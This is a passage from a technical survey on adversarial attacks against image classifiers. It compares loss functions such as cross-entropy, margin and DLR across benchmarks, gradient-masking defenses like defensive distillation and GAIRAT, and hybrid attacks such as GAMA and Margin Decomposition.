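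The five models also show why one fixed step size isn't enough. Plain PGD worked best on them with a step of twice the budget, whichever of the three losses it used. A signed step of that size moves almost every pixel to one end of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between extreme images instead of increasing the loss gradually. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search and suspect that these defenses make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

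On the model with the 21-point difference, the size of DLR's lead depends on the step:

| Step size in plain PGD | Margin | DLR | DLR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the budget | 66.49% | 54.84% | 11.65 points |
| A quarter of the budget | 65.86% | 49.01% | 16.85 points |
| Twice the budget | 56.71% | 35.15% | 21.56 points |

The APGD results don't establish how large the difference is here. APGD starts with the largest of these step sizes but then reduces it. It left accuracy at about 64% with the margin loss and 37% with DLR, a lead of about 27 points for DLR, but with either loss it was weaker than plain PGD with the largest step.

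### Euclidean budgets and randomized defenses

Under Euclidean budgets, the three losses performed almost equally well. Croce and Hein tested six models, five for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. With APGD, the robust accuracies under the different losses differed by at most 0.8 points on each model. Cross-entropy was the strongest on four of the five CIFAR-10 models.

The Euclidean norm may not be why the gaps between losses are small here. All six models were trained with some form of adversarial training, and such models usually show small gaps under the maximum norm too. The comparison didn't include a defense like that of Atzmon and colleagues, so it can't show whether large gaps would disappear under a Euclidean budget.

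Cross-entropy produced stronger attacks than DLR on randomized defenses, which make random choices when they classify an image, so the same image can get different predictions. Croce and Hein tested six of these defenses. They attacked three with one untargeted run of APGD for each loss, averaging 20 gradients at each step. The other three are versions of a single defense. They attacked one version with five restarts and no averaging, then reused the adversarial images on the other two. In all nine comparisons, cross-entropy left robust accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 points lower than DLR did. The nine results are not independent, because six come from the single defense, tested at two budgets.

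Cross-entropy may do better here because it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first misclassification. The model's randomness might cause an image just across the decision boundary to be classified correctly the next time, but it is less likely to reverse a more confident mistake. Stopping the attack at the first success would remove this advantage, so that rule suits only deterministic models.

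### What newer benchmarks compare

Newer benchmarks control the amount of computation more carefully, but they rank complete implementations rather than losses. The main one, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack gets 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps, because attacks can use different numbers of passes per step. For example, some code for the C&W attack computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. With a fixed number of passes, that code gets fewer steps for a reason unrelated to the margin loss.

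AttackBench records the smallest successful change an attack finds for each image and plots robust accuracy against the budget. Its optimality score compares the area under this curve with the area under the curve built from the best result any attack achieved on each image. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result on every image, and 0% means it never succeeded within the budgets tested. The final score is an average over several models.

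In one comparison, the loss seems to have a very large effect. On ImageNet under the maximum norm, APGD scored 97% with the code in AdvLib, an attack library, and 39.1% with the original code. Under the Euclidean norm, the scores were 95.9% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses DLR by default and that the original code used cross-entropy.

The loss is unlikely to explain most of that difference. The same two implementations performed similarly on CIFAR-10. On Croce and Hein's ImageNet model, APGD left 30.9% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with DLR under the maximum norm, so DLR was slightly weaker. Cross-entropy might saturate on the one undefended model among AttackBench's four ImageNet models, but even a complete failure there would lower the average score by at most 25 points, less than half of the difference. Running each implementation with both losses would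 separate the effect of the loss from that of the code.

The number of restarts caused a similar difference on CIFAR-10 when APGD was run with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes. APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the ART library, which used five random starts by default instead of one. The extra starts used up the available passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists restarts and the choice of loss as common causes of differences between implementations. The paper presents an online leaderboard for choosing attacks, but a high rank doesn't show that an attack's loss is better.

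AttackBench supports the explanation of the missing-sign case, since nearly all its top-ranked attacks normalize the gradient or otherwise prevent its size from determining the step. It also allows a comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks using equal computation. On ImageNet, AdvLib's implementation of targeted APGD scored 99.2% under the maximum norm, compared with 97% for the untargeted version. On CIFAR-10, the scores were nearly equal, at 97.6% and 97.5%.

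### Loss curves cannot replace robust accuracy

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the loss at every step of PGD, but used only cross-entropy. The attacks targeted small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grayscale clothing images. Two were adversarially trained, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. After 20 steps, their mean losses were 0.388 and 0.440 respectively, yet Durgule reports robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, and concludes that mean loss doesn't reliably distinguish robust models.

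Those losses are for attacks with a budget of 0.1, but the accuracies are for attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the two models had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses went with similar accuracies. This comparison therefore doesn't establish the conclusion, which may still be right because cross-entropy doesn't determine whether a prediction is correct.

Durgule also recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified. That measure would be more useful for comparing losses, because it depends only on the predictions, while the loss values have different scales.

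## Which defenses held up against only one loss?

Most defenses that held up against only one loss withstood cross-entropy and failed against a loss that uses the logits directly. In some, such as defensive distillation, the logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Others kept a usable gradient but still misled attacks that used cross-entropy, and a few of these also misled attacks that used the margin loss. On several randomized and energy-based models, however, attacks were stronger with cross-entropy than with DLR.

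### How defensive distillation inflates the logits

Distillation normally trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and aims at robustness instead. It relies on a temperature T, which divides the logits before softmax. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
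2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives to each class.
3. Train a second network to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, then use it at a temperature of 1.

Training at T = 100 encourages large logits, because each logit is divided by 100 before the softmax. To give the true class in the running example a probability of 0.952, the network must output logits of 800, 500 and 100 instead of 8, 5 and 1. When the temperature is set back to 1, the gap to the runner-up is 300, far above the limit of about 103 at which the whole cross-entropy gradient becomes zero in single precision. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

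Distillation looked very effective in the first results. Carlini and Wagner summarize them as a drop in attack success from 95% to 0.5%, while Papernot and McDaniel report a drop from 97% to 0.45% on MNIST. Papernot and McDaniel also tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single signed step that uses the whole budget. At a budget of 0.3, it succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

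### Two ways to undo distillation

The 0.5% figure came from an attack that, unlike PGD, picks pixels two at a time and sets them to black or white until the model predicts a chosen class. When its designers tested it on distilled networks, they used gradients of the softmax output, which had rounded to zero because the logits were so large.

A version of the attack that uses the logits also failed. It selects pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the other logits. It therefore rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if that pixel also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, although that class is irrelevant to the prediction. Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits. Larger logits can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying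 every logit by 100 leaves the attack's ranking of the pixels unchanged. Distillation must also have changed the relative sizes of the logits' slopes.

Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the logits by T, apply softmax, and take the gradient of the result. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled network with T = 100, the new attack produced the chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but the comparison provides no evidence that distillation adds robustness.

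Their better-known paper, from later the same year, uses attacks based on logits instead of softmax outputs. These attacks succeeded on every image tested, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a random target class, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and measure of change | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
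|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Euclidean | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest pixel change | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest pixel change | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the attacks needed changes about 80% larger than without distillation. Even so, those changes were only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is below the common budget of 8/255.

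Dividing the logits by T repaired other attacks that used cross-entropy, but distillation still stopped the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

### Classes as fixed points

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Pang, Xu and colleagues replaced the training loss. Each class has a fixed center, a point in the network's feature space. Training minimizes the squared distance between an image's features and the center of its class, and the model predicts the class with the nearest center. Training does not use softmax, but the model can still apply it afterwards to turn the distances into probabilities.

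An attacker who uses cross-entropy takes the negative distance to each class's center as that class's logit. Training places an image very close to its own class's center, so the gap between the top two logits is roughly the distance between two centers. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap large enough for the cross-entropy gradient to underflow.

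This defense kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under APGD-T. Croce and Hein also ran six versions of PGD against it. With cross-entropy, these attacks left accuracy between 85.67% and 86.23%, almost the same for every step size, as on the model that Atzmon and colleagues trained. With the margin loss, the same six attacks reduced accuracy to between 0.47% and 1.88%.

Dividing the logits, which had worked on distillation, helped much less here. Tramèr and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. A likely reason is that the nine rival logits are almost equal. After the division, cross-entropy gives all nine classes similar weight, so the attack pushes the features away from their own center without bringing them close to any other. Tramèr and colleagues then minimized the distance to each wrong center in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. (Their starting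 figure of 24% is far below the 89.48% under APGD-CE, and the papers don't explain the difference. A targeted cross-entropy attack would be one explanation, because its gradient survives large logits.)

Adding adversarial training to the center loss gave the model real robustness, but testing it with cross-entropy alone still led to an overestimate. Accuracy was 57.07% under APGD-CE and 43.50% under APGD-T.

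A defense by Verma and Swami computed its outputs in a way that made the gradient unstable. It assigns each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate network for each digit of the codeword, and predicts the class with the nearest codeword. The code applied a sigmoid function to each network's output, took a logarithm, and then applied softmax. The cross-entropy attack then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to the margin loss, which reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class with five restarts reduced it to below 5%.

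The original paper showed almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier with ten equally common classes can then get more than about 10% right.

### Defenses that also misled the margin loss

Three related defenses change how adversarial training makes its examples. Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training and Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation training both alter the labels as well as the images. Zhang and Wang's feature scattering moves the features of a whole batch of images at once. The table compares these defenses with the center loss, using Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The margin figures are rounded, and the last column gives the accuracy the developers reported.

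| Defense | APGD-CE | APGD, margin | APGD-DLR | APGD-T | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center loss | 89.48% | 0% | 0.49% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Center loss with adversarial training | 57.07% | 44% | 44.56% | 43.50% | 55.0% |
| Bilateral, first model | 59.09% | 55% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 58.6% |
| Bilateral, second model | 69.62% | 64% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 66.9% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 64% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 68.7% |
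| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 52% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 60.6% |

The untargeted margin and DLR attacks used five restarts and APGD-CE used none, but this matters little because cross-entropy with five restarts still left robust accuracy at about 68% on the second bilateral model and 69% on the interpolation model.

On both center-loss models, accuracy under attack is nearly the same for every loss except cross-entropy, which suggests that the softmax causes the difference. Softmax underflow can't explain the results in the last four rows, because the margin loss doesn't use a softmax and still leaves accuracy between 52% and 64%.

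The altered labels may be one cause. Training a network to give several wrong classes some probability may leave their logits nearly tied. Cross-entropy would then push toward all of them, and the margin loss would keep switching between them. DLR tends by design to separate the runner-up from the third class, and a targeted attack stays with one class throughout. This explanation matches the order of the columns, but Croce and Hein didn't test it. PGD also worked best on these models with very large steps, so a rugged loss surface may contribute.

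The wrong loss can mislead someone choosing between defenses. Of the two bilateral models, the second looks 10.5 points more robust than the first under APGD-CE but is 3.9 points less robust under APGD-T. The reported accuracies for all four models are within four points of the APGD-CE results, so the original tests probably missed much the same weaknesses.

### GAIRAT and the opposite rescaling

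Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each training image by how many PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify it. A low count suggests that the image is close to the decision boundary, so its adversarial version gets a larger weight in the training loss. The weights are all equal early in training, before the decision boundaries are meaningful.

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 without extra data. They attacked it with PGD on cross-entropy, using PGD-20 (20 steps, one random start) and PGD+ (40 steps, five random starts). Multiplying the logits by 10 before softmax lowered accuracy from roughly 55% to 44%, according to the abstract.

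| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Friendly adversarial training uses adversarial images that are only just misclassified. GAIRAT does much better than ordinary adversarial training against the unscaled attacks, but it ranks last when each model is attacked at the scale that works best against it.

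Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to vanished gradients returning, and cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment, but that experiment divided the logits. Multiplying them moves softmax closer to saturation, so it can't fix underflow, and it probably explains why the attack became so much weaker on the other two models.

The weights on the rival classes offer a better explanation. Suppose a model gives an image logits of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Cross-entropy then gives the two rivals weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the running example, with weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the attack concentrates on the runner-up. GAIRAT may well leave gaps this small between logits, because it gives little weight to images far from the boundary and so does little to make the model more confident about them. If this is right, the margin loss should do about as well as the rescaled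 attack without searching for the best multiplier.

Running the attack for longer didn't expose the problem. GAIRAT's developers had tested it with 200 small PGD steps, and its accuracy hardly fell.

### A recent case

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) proposes ConjMask, a defense that trains on partly masked inputs and uses no adversarial training. It strongly resisted standard gradient attacks at 8/255, but its accuracy under APGD-DLR was 1.28% on a ResNet-18 and 0.20% on an EfficientNet-B0. The paper itself reports this as a remaining weakness.

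They then added a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that encourages consistent outputs for different views of an image. On the ResNet-18, accuracy under APGD-DLR rose to nearly the 42.27% of a TRADES model. It rose to 28.36% on the EfficientNet-B0, but only from 13.96% to 15.91% on a small vision transformer. The EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer also lost accuracy under PGD and APGD-CE.

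The repaired models need testing with a targeted attack before anyone relies on these figures. DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so smaller logits alone can't explain the improvement. But a variance penalty also brings the logits of the incorrect classes closer together, and an untargeted attack may fail when those logits are nearly equal.

### Where cross-entropy beats DLR

Cross-entropy did better on some randomized defenses, including an ensemble of networks, ME-Net, and JEM. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. JEM, a joint energy-based model, is trained to use its logits both as class scores and as a measure of how plausible the image is. JEM's three versions differ in how many random refinement steps they apply to the image before classifying it.

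| Defense, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 48.81% | 49.37% | 51.48% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 30.1% | 31.9% | 52.8% |
| ME-Net | 21.5% | 24.3% | 40.8% |
| JEM, 10 steps | 11.69% | 15.88% | 47.6% |
| JEM, 1 step | 9.15% | 13.85% | 41.8% |
| JEM, 0 steps | 7.19% | 12.63% | 19.8% |

Croce and Hein's explanation is that a more confident mistake is more likely to survive the randomness. This is plausible for the ensemble and ME-Net, but it doesn't fit JEM. They say randomness has little influence on the zero-step version of JEM, yet that version has the largest gap, at 5.4 points. Something else must favor cross-entropy there, possibly DLR's push on the third class. A run with the margin loss would help test this.

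On ME-Net, how the attack handled randomness mattered far more than which loss it used. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy from 35% to 15% by averaging 40 gradients at each step, each computed with a different set of pixels deleted. The version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%.

### When every loss gives the same wrong answer

The k-winners-take-all defense is designed to make gradients useless. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the logits jump. The gradient is accurate between jumps, but it doesn't predict the logits beyond the next jump.

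Croce and Hein attacked an adversarially trained model of this type using APGD with five restarts. Accuracy was 32.38% with cross-entropy, about 32.1% with the margin loss and 31.27% with DLR. All three losses overstated the model's robustness, even though their results were similar. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and a longer run with 10,000 queries and ten restarts reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. FAB, which relies on local gradients, found no adversarial examples.

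Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense with ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss had not been the problem. At each step, they averaged its gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image, which smoothed out the jumps. On a ResNet-18 with the same defense, accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training, and from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% with it.

### What a gap between losses shows

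If one attack leaves a classifier with 70% accuracy and another leaves it with 30%, the weaker attack failed to find an existing adversarial example for at least 40% of the images. The gap doesn't show how many the stronger attack missed.

The gap also doesn't identify the cause. The missing sign in one defense's PGD code produced a gap of more than 20 points that had little to do with the defense. Once a tester has ruled out such errors and matched the settings, the pattern across several attacks is more informative.

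| Pattern | Example | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|
| Only cross-entropy leaves high accuracy | Center loss | Very large logits |
| Cross-entropy improves when the logits grow | GAIRAT | Push spread over too many classes |
| Cross-entropy and margin fail, targeted attacks work | Bilateral adversarial training | Push toward the wrong class |
| All losses agree, but a gradient-free attack does better | k-winners-take-all | Misleading logit gradients |

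A small gap in accuracy between losses is weaker evidence than a large one. All the losses combine the same logit gradients, so if those gradients are misleading, weighting them differently may not help. Two attacks can also leave a model with similar accuracy while succeeding on different images. On the second bilateral model, APGD-T left 29.73% accuracy and FAB left 29.10%, but the full AutoAttack left 26.93%.

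Testing with an unlimited budget is a check that doesn't require comparing losses. In the ballot tests by Mahmood and colleagues, which used such a budget, all three iterative attacks with cross-entropy failed to reduce the ResNet-20's accuracy to 0%. On one version of the network, the single-step fast gradient sign method did reach 0%. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, so the iterative attacks' failure there is a sign of gradient masking.

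Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that for any attack, someone could design a defense that stops it without being robust, so no fixed set of losses can prove a defense robust. AutoAttack was tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely.

### A loss with four terms

Some defenses also try to detect adversarial images, which tempts attackers to add a loss term for every check. For example, the detector whose PGD code lacked the sign accepts an image only if the prediction stays stable under random noise and a short attack can change it. Ordinary images tend to pass both checks. An adversarial image that the classifier labels with high confidence fails the second check, and one that barely crosses the decision boundary fails the first.

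The developers tested their detector with a loss that added four terms:

- cross-entropy, to change the prediction
- a penalty for predictions that vary under noise
- a term that rewards images whose prediction changes after one gradient step toward another class
- a similar term for a step involving the target class

The last two terms aren't differentiable, so the attack had to approximate their gradients. Only the cross-entropy term had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimizer could satisfy all four terms at once, and suspected that cross-entropy would dominate. It is also hard to tell which term is responsible when such an attack fails.

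Their own attack needed no combined loss. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confident adversarial image, then searched along the straight line from it to the original. If a point on the line was stable under noise but too far from the boundary, they moved toward the original. If it was too close to the boundary, they moved back. If a point failed both checks, they started again with a new adversarial image. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

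An attack with a short loss can also optimize the wrong quantity. Another of the thirteen defenses trains one detector per class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its developers tested it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized the lead of one wrong class's detector over all the others, and repeated this for each wrong class. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the defense's threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

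## Does it help to use several losses in one attack?

Using several losses usually helps if they push the image in different directions. A tester can run a separate attack with each loss and count a success if any of them works, change the loss partway through one run, or optimize several losses together. Antoniou and colleagues tried all three approaches on 15 robust CIFAR-10 models, each with 100 steps in total. The table shows their average results.

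| Use of the 100 steps | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 58.47% |
| Margin loss only | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum of both losses, better of two weightings | 56.87% |
| Margin loss for 50 steps, then cross-entropy for 50 | 56.20% |
| Separate 50-step runs with each loss, counting any success | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy for 50 steps, then margin loss for 50 | 55.80% |

The best combination of losses outperforms the margin loss by more than a point with no extra computation. Running the losses separately gives three quarters of that gain. Random restarts help much less. Giving a similar three-loss attack five restarts instead of one lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points on every model.

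### Counting any success

A union of attacks counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds, so it is at least as strong as its best member. It is stronger when other members succeed on images where the best one fails. Croce and Hein tested a model from sensible adversarial training, which limits how far the training attack may raise the loss. The model's robust accuracy was 35.41% under FAB, 35.93% under targeted APGD, and 34.22% under all four AutoAttack attacks together. So for at least 1.19% of the test images, FAB failed and another attack succeeded.

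Such gains are uncommon. In the main AutoAttack results, the union of attacks improved on the best single attack by at most 0.1 points on 31 of the 46 models, and by more than one point on only five.

The union is more useful as protection against choosing a weak attack, because the best member varies. Targeted APGD was usually the strongest on CIFAR-10 and Square Attack on MNIST. In their worst cases, the individual attacks fell short of the best member by almost 12 points (targeted APGD), 59 (FAB), 70 (Square Attack) and 89 (APGD with cross-entropy). These attacks differ in much more than their losses, so the separate 50-step runs above are better evidence about the losses.

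### Changing the loss during a run

Antoniou and colleagues illustrate switching with a linear classifier that has three classes and two input values. The true class has a logit of 0.105, the runner-up −0.442 and the third class −0.488. The runner-up is slightly ahead, but the third class is easier to reach: its boundary with the true class is 0.50 away, against 0.72 for the runner-up's. The paper's Euclidean budget of 0.4 must be a mistake, because it contains no adversarial example. With a budget of 0.51, the same classifier gives these results:

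| Loss | Final gap between the highest rival and the true class | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.16 | No |
| Cross-entropy | −0.04 | No |
| Margin, then cross-entropy | −0.04 | No |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 0.01 | Yes |

With the margin loss alone, the attack moves the input toward the runner-up class and reaches the perturbation limit before it succeeds. Cross-entropy gives the runner-up and the third class similar weight and moves the input close to the third class, but it also fails, because about 40% of the weight still goes to the original runner-up. If the attack switches to the margin loss at that point, it narrowly succeeds, because the third class is now the highest-scoring wrong class and gets all the weight. In the reverse order, the attack fails because cross-entropy moves the input back to the point where cross-entropy alone fails.

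The same pattern appears in real networks. Across 25 models, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet, compared with the better of the two losses alone. Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed the result by at most 0.06 points. Switching losses therefore doesn't help by itself, and the margin loss and DLR are probably too similar for it to help.

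### Starting APGD with cross-entropy

Al-Najjar and Jelasity apply the same idea to APGD. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy in APGD's initialization phase and untargeted DLR in the main loop, and Variant B swaps the two. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps and one restart.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 70.28% | 272 |
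| Variant B, DLR then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| APGD-DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Variant A, cross-entropy then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 |

Variant A+ comes within 0.15 points of targeted APGD in a seventh of the time. Over all 12 combinations of model and budget, Variant A was 0.18 to 1.10 points stronger than APGD-DLR. Variant A+ was within 0.2 points of targeted APGD in all but one of the combinations. The exception was a model for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), where it was 0.70 points behind. Variant B was weaker than APGD-DLR in all eight cases that included it, though stronger than APGD-CE.

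Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe the initialization phase as averaging the gradient over several passes to handle randomized models. On a non-randomized model, this amounts to a single gradient, so cross-entropy would determine only the first step. However, that step is twice the perturbation budget, so it may affect which wrong class the attack approaches.

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR may also make APGD keep returning to the image where the DLR phase started. APGD goes back to its best recorded image whenever it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is never negative, and DLR is never positive while the model classifies the image correctly. If the record from the cross-entropy phase carries over, no unsuccessful DLR step can beat it. The paper doesn't say whether the code resets the record.

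Variant A+ adds a few steps that use the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed, to push the image away from the class ranked tenth. It stops these steps when the class in tenth place stops changing. Suppose the true class has a logit of 8, the runner-up 5, the third class 1, the fourth −1 and the tenth −4. The loss's denominator is then 8, and the weights multiplied by it are −0.5 for the true class, 0 for the runner-up, 0.75 each for the third and fourth classes, and −1 for the tenth. These steps therefore also push toward the third and fourth classes, which may help when the runner-up is the wrong class to target.

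The speed advantage depends on using one restart. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attacks five restarts on four public models, Variant A+ took more than half as long as targeted APGD. The evidence is weak for their suggestion to replace APGD-DLR with a hybrid inside AutoAttack. In a union with targeted APGD, the two hybrids and APGD-DLR gave results within 0.04 points of each other on 11 of the 12 combinations, and APGD-DLR was slightly better on the other one. The version of AutoAttack that Croce and Hein recommend doesn't include untargeted DLR, so it has no APGD-DLR to replace.

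### Why the order matters

Cross-entropy works better at the start because it takes every wrong class into account, at least when the logit gaps are small. At that point, the attack still has most of its iterations left, and its steps are large enough to change direction. The margin loss and DLR work better at the end, when the attack has found a promising wrong class and needs to raise its logit above that of the true class. Using cross-entropy at the end can waste the last steps on raising the logits of classes that won't overtake the true class.

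The results of Antoniou and colleagues fit this account. Starting with cross-entropy worked better than ending with it on all 15 CIFAR-10 models they tested, whether the other loss was the margin loss or DLR. Sequential Difference Maximization, described earlier, also effectively starts with cross-entropy.

### Margin Decomposition

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain the benefit of an opening stage differently in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The margin gradient has two parts, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If they have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines the direction of the step. In their one-dimensional example, the input starts at 0 and can move up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true-class logit, and moving left raises the runner-up's. The true-class logit has the steeper slope, so the attack goes to 2 and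 fails, although the model misclassifies the input at −2.

The Margin Decomposition (MD) attack uses only one of the two parts of the margin loss for its first 20 steps, switching to the other part at each restart. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin loss. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and shrinks to zero.

On 17 CIFAR-10 defenses, robust accuracy was 0.5 to 6.4 points lower under MD than under the best of four other untargeted attacks. The table includes the four defenses with the largest imbalance problem, according to Ma and colleagues, and TRADES for comparison.

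| Defense | Best other untargeted attack | MD | Targeted DLR | Targeted MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 50.85% | 45.07% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 46.32% | 39.91% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 44.73% | 39.39% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Feature scattering | 44.89% | 42.16% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| TRADES | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.53% | 52.51% |

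Targeted DLR was stronger than untargeted MD on all 17 defenses, though it used more steps. When both attacks were targeted, their results differed by at most 0.06 points on 13 of the 17. Much of MD's gain therefore seems to come from finding a better rival class, which a targeted attack does anyway.

The idea of imbalance also has a mathematical weakness. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes neither the predictions nor the margin loss, but it changes both parts of the margin gradient. The size of the imbalance and the direction of MD's first 20 steps therefore depend on something that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio they use to measure the imbalance doesn't predict robustness.

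Their experiment on label smoothing, which trains a model to give some probability to the wrong classes, is more persuasive. Label smoothing raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but its accuracy under MD barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Bilateral training, adversarial interpolation and feature scattering all soften their labels, so this supports the earlier suggestion that altered labels helped make cross-entropy less effective for attacking those defenses.

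Antoniou and colleagues suggest that MD works because it changes the loss, not because it corrects an imbalance. Their PGD attack, which used three complete losses in turn with MD's step sizes, was stronger than MD on 13 of 15 models. But the 15 models include none of the six defenses that Ma and colleagues had identified as imbalanced, where the imbalance explanation would matter most.

### A term that fades

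Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, change the loss gradually. Their attack, GAMA, maximizes

(p_r − p_y) + λ · (squared distance between the current and original probabilities)

Here r is the runner-up class. The first part is the probability margin loss, which GAMA used four years before Xie and colleagues based an attack on it. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to 0 over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the last 75 steps use only the probability margin loss.

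The gradient of the added term is

2λ Σ (current p_i − original p_i) ∇p_i

The term weighted by λ pushes each probability further in the direction it has already moved. Suppose the running example's probabilities change from 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001 to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With λ at 50, the full loss gives the three probability gradients weights of about −6.2, 3.3 and 2.9. The third class has gained the most, so it gets almost as much weight as the runner-up. The probability margin alone would give it no weight.

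Sriramanan and colleagues tested the parts on a TRADES model with 100 steps and one run:

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| Logit margin | 54.19% |
| Probability margin | 53.94% |
| Probability margin with the added term | 53.73% |
| Full GAMA, with the fading term | 53.29% |

Adding the term and then fading it out together account for up to 0.65 points, although some of this may come from the random noise at the start of the attack. With ten steps and a constant weight, the term didn't help.

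One run of GAMA was stronger than five restarts of APGD-DLR on all ten CIFAR-10 models in the main comparison, by 0.75 to 2.8 points. It also came within 0.4 points of an attack that targeted five classes in turn. Antoniou and colleagues again suspect that changing the loss explains the gain. With the same step sizes, their three-loss attack beat GAMA on 11 of 15 models, though most of those differences were below 0.2 points.

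### Optimizing several losses together

The simplest way to optimize two losses is to add them, but their gradients can have very different sizes. With the margin loss added, PGD's sign step no longer removes the small factor (0.048 in the running example) that scales the cross-entropy gradient. If the two losses are weighted equally, the third class gets only about a twentieth of the share of the weight it has under cross-entropy alone, so the attack is nearly the same as one on the margin loss alone. This may be why the weighted sum in the first table gained so little.

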